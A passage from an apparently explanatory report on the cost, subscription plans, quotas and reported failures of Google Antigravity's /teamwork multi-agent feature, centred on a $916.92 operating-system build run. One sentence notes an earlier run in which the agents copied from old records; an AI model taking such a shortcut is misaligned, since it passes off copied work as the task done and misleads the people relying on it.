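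In a /teamwork run, falsifier and critic agents raise many of the objections that a researcher would otherwise have to type. The user can still put a proof outline, a few small cases and known dead ends in the brief, and should still look up the cited theorems afterwards. Specialists obtained most of the February results using an internal version of Gemini Deep Think, so those results are not a guide to what a beginner could achieve.

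### What the operating system cost

The best public figures on cost come from the operating system that Google built in May with Gemini 3.5 Flash. At API prices, which developers pay by the token, the run would have cost $916.92. That averages about $10 for each of its 93 subagents, about 6 cents for each of its 15,314 calls to the model, and about 35 cents per million tokens.

The price per token is low partly because of caching. Only about 339 million of the 2.6 billion tokens were fresh input. Most of the others were probably text that the model reread from a cache, for which AI companies usually charge much less. Without a cache, it would have been much more expensive for the agents to keep rereading the project's files.

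According to mcp.directory's *Antigravity 2.0* (2026), the run took 12 hours, so the team made a call about every three seconds and spent about $76 an hour.

For that money, Google got a system with its own kernel, memory management, file system, and video and keyboard drivers, which could run a free version of Doom. It lacked floating-point arithmetic (the usual way computers calculate with decimal fractions), hardware acceleration, complex multithreading and security isolation between programs, and it could not decode complex audio or video. Google admitted that the code was not as good as an experienced developer's. Its agent teams later built a photo editor, a messaging app and a collaboration platform, which Google described as usable starting points that did not match commercial products.

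The $916.92 covers one successful run. It apparently leaves out the earlier run in which the agents copied from old records, and it certainly leaves out the time Google's staff spent on many thousands of lines of prompts. Users benefit from those prompts for free, but they have to pay for their own failed runs, so if half of such runs failed, each success would cost about $1,800.

KIberblick reports that Google's November post gives no costs, in tokens or money, for two later and larger projects, the Zircon kernel and libgav1. At the May team's hourly rate, the two weeks on Zircon would have cost about $26,000. The real cost could easily be several times higher or lower, because the Zircon team used a different model and may have had more agents working at once.

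### Plans and quotas

Most people would run /teamwork on a subscription instead of paying API prices. In May, Google restricted the preview to the $200-a-month version of its AI Ultra plan. It introduced a $100 version the same day, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app now has compute-based usage limits*. Subscribers to the $100 version could not use the command until June, when Google extended it to all paid plans.

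Agentpedia's *Antigravity Plans, AI Credits & Overages Explained* lists these plans, checked against Google's documentation on October 30:

| Plan | US price per month | Includes Gemini 4 Argon | Quota refreshes | Can buy extra credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No | Weekly | No |
| AI Plus | $4.99 | No | Weekly | No |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | Yes | Every five hours, up to a weekly limit | Yes |
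| AI Ultra 5x | $99.99 | Yes | Every five hours, up to a higher weekly limit | Yes |
| AI Ultra 20x | $199.99 | Yes | Every five hours, up to a higher weekly limit | Yes |

Google has not said which plan /teamwork now requires, but /teamwork's use of Gemini 4 models suggests at least AI Pro, if the list of models available on each plan has not changed since October. Companies can also get Antigravity through Google Cloud, from $30 per user per month.

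Google does not publish the size of any quota. Google (2025) explained in December that use depends on the "work done" by the agent, so a simple request takes less of the quota than a hard one. The weekly limit matters most for a long team run because, according to Agentpedia's *Antigravity Quota*, the five-hour refreshes no longer help once a user reaches that limit.

Google warned in May that running a team would use up the weekly quota within a couple of tasks, and perhaps halfway through the first, even for subscribers on the $200 plan. If the quota covered half of a run like the one that built the operating system, credits for the other half would cost about $460 at API prices.

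Google says that Ultra 20x gives 20 times as much use as Pro. If this applies to the weekly limits, a job that takes one week's quota on Ultra 20x would take four weeks' quota on Ultra 5x and 20 weeks' on Pro. So when Google opened the preview to all paid plans in June, Pro subscribers could try small jobs, but large ones were hardly practical without credits.

Users can choose what happens when the quota runs out overnight. With the overage setting on "Never", Antigravity waits for the next refresh, which may be days away. With "Always", it spends credits automatically. Because users buy credits in advance, a team that gets stuck can't spend more than the balance unless the user has turned on automatic top-ups. Anyone who leaves a team alone for a weekend should probably turn automatic top-ups off.

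Academics may not have to pay for the subscription. KIberblick reports that 10,000 university researchers can apply for six months of free access to the highest plan. If that is Ultra 20x, each place is worth about $1,200. A project that exceeds the weekly limits could still need credits.

A company with its own equivalent of Zircon could ask a /teamwork team to translate it, but the team would not have the Rewrite pattern, which Google designed for the job and had still not released in November.

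The computer requirements are modest. According to Copes, the app runs on macOS 13 or later, Windows 10 and 11, and several versions of Linux. In May, the larger inconvenience was having to keep the machine awake for the whole run. On December 5, TecStudio's *Google Antigravity chega a 5 milhões de usuários semanais* (2026) reported that Antigravity had remote agents with new features. If /teamwork can use remote agents, users might no longer have to keep their machines awake.

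### What users have run into

The available reports from Google's developer forum are mostly about the preview. Because people tend to post there when something has gone wrong, the reports can show what kinds of trouble users had, but not how common it was.

In July, several people, including an AI Ultra subscriber, reported in the thread */teamwork-preview command not working* that the command failed as soon as it tried to start a subagent, because Antigravity could not find a valid model for the subagent to use. One person got the same error with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and another said the command had worked three days earlier. Google replied that the command was still a preview and asked for server logs. Nobody in the thread reported a fix.

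Desmack complained that the failed team run had "destroyed my token count", and got the job done only after switching back to ordinary Antigravity. Trying without /teamwork first would have used fewer tokens, and is probably sensible for most jobs that a single agent has a reasonable chance of finishing.

Quotas can be tight even without a team. In *Tokenomics for Ultra*, a subscriber reported using 77% of the weekly limit for Gemini models in two two-hour sessions. At that rate, the weekly quota would last a little over five hours. The same person had earlier been able to work eight to ten hours a day, so a user can't safely plan a long run from what the quota allowed a month ago.

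Users have also asked who pays when the service fails. In *AI Ultra advertises a 5-hour quota reset with no weekly cap*, a thread from April, before /teamwork existed, one subscriber asked whether a session that Google's servers had cut off still counted against the quota. According to Agentpedia, credits already used for activity count as spent, but a failure doesn't reduce the remaining balance. A team that fails after ten hours has therefore probably used ten hours' worth of credits.
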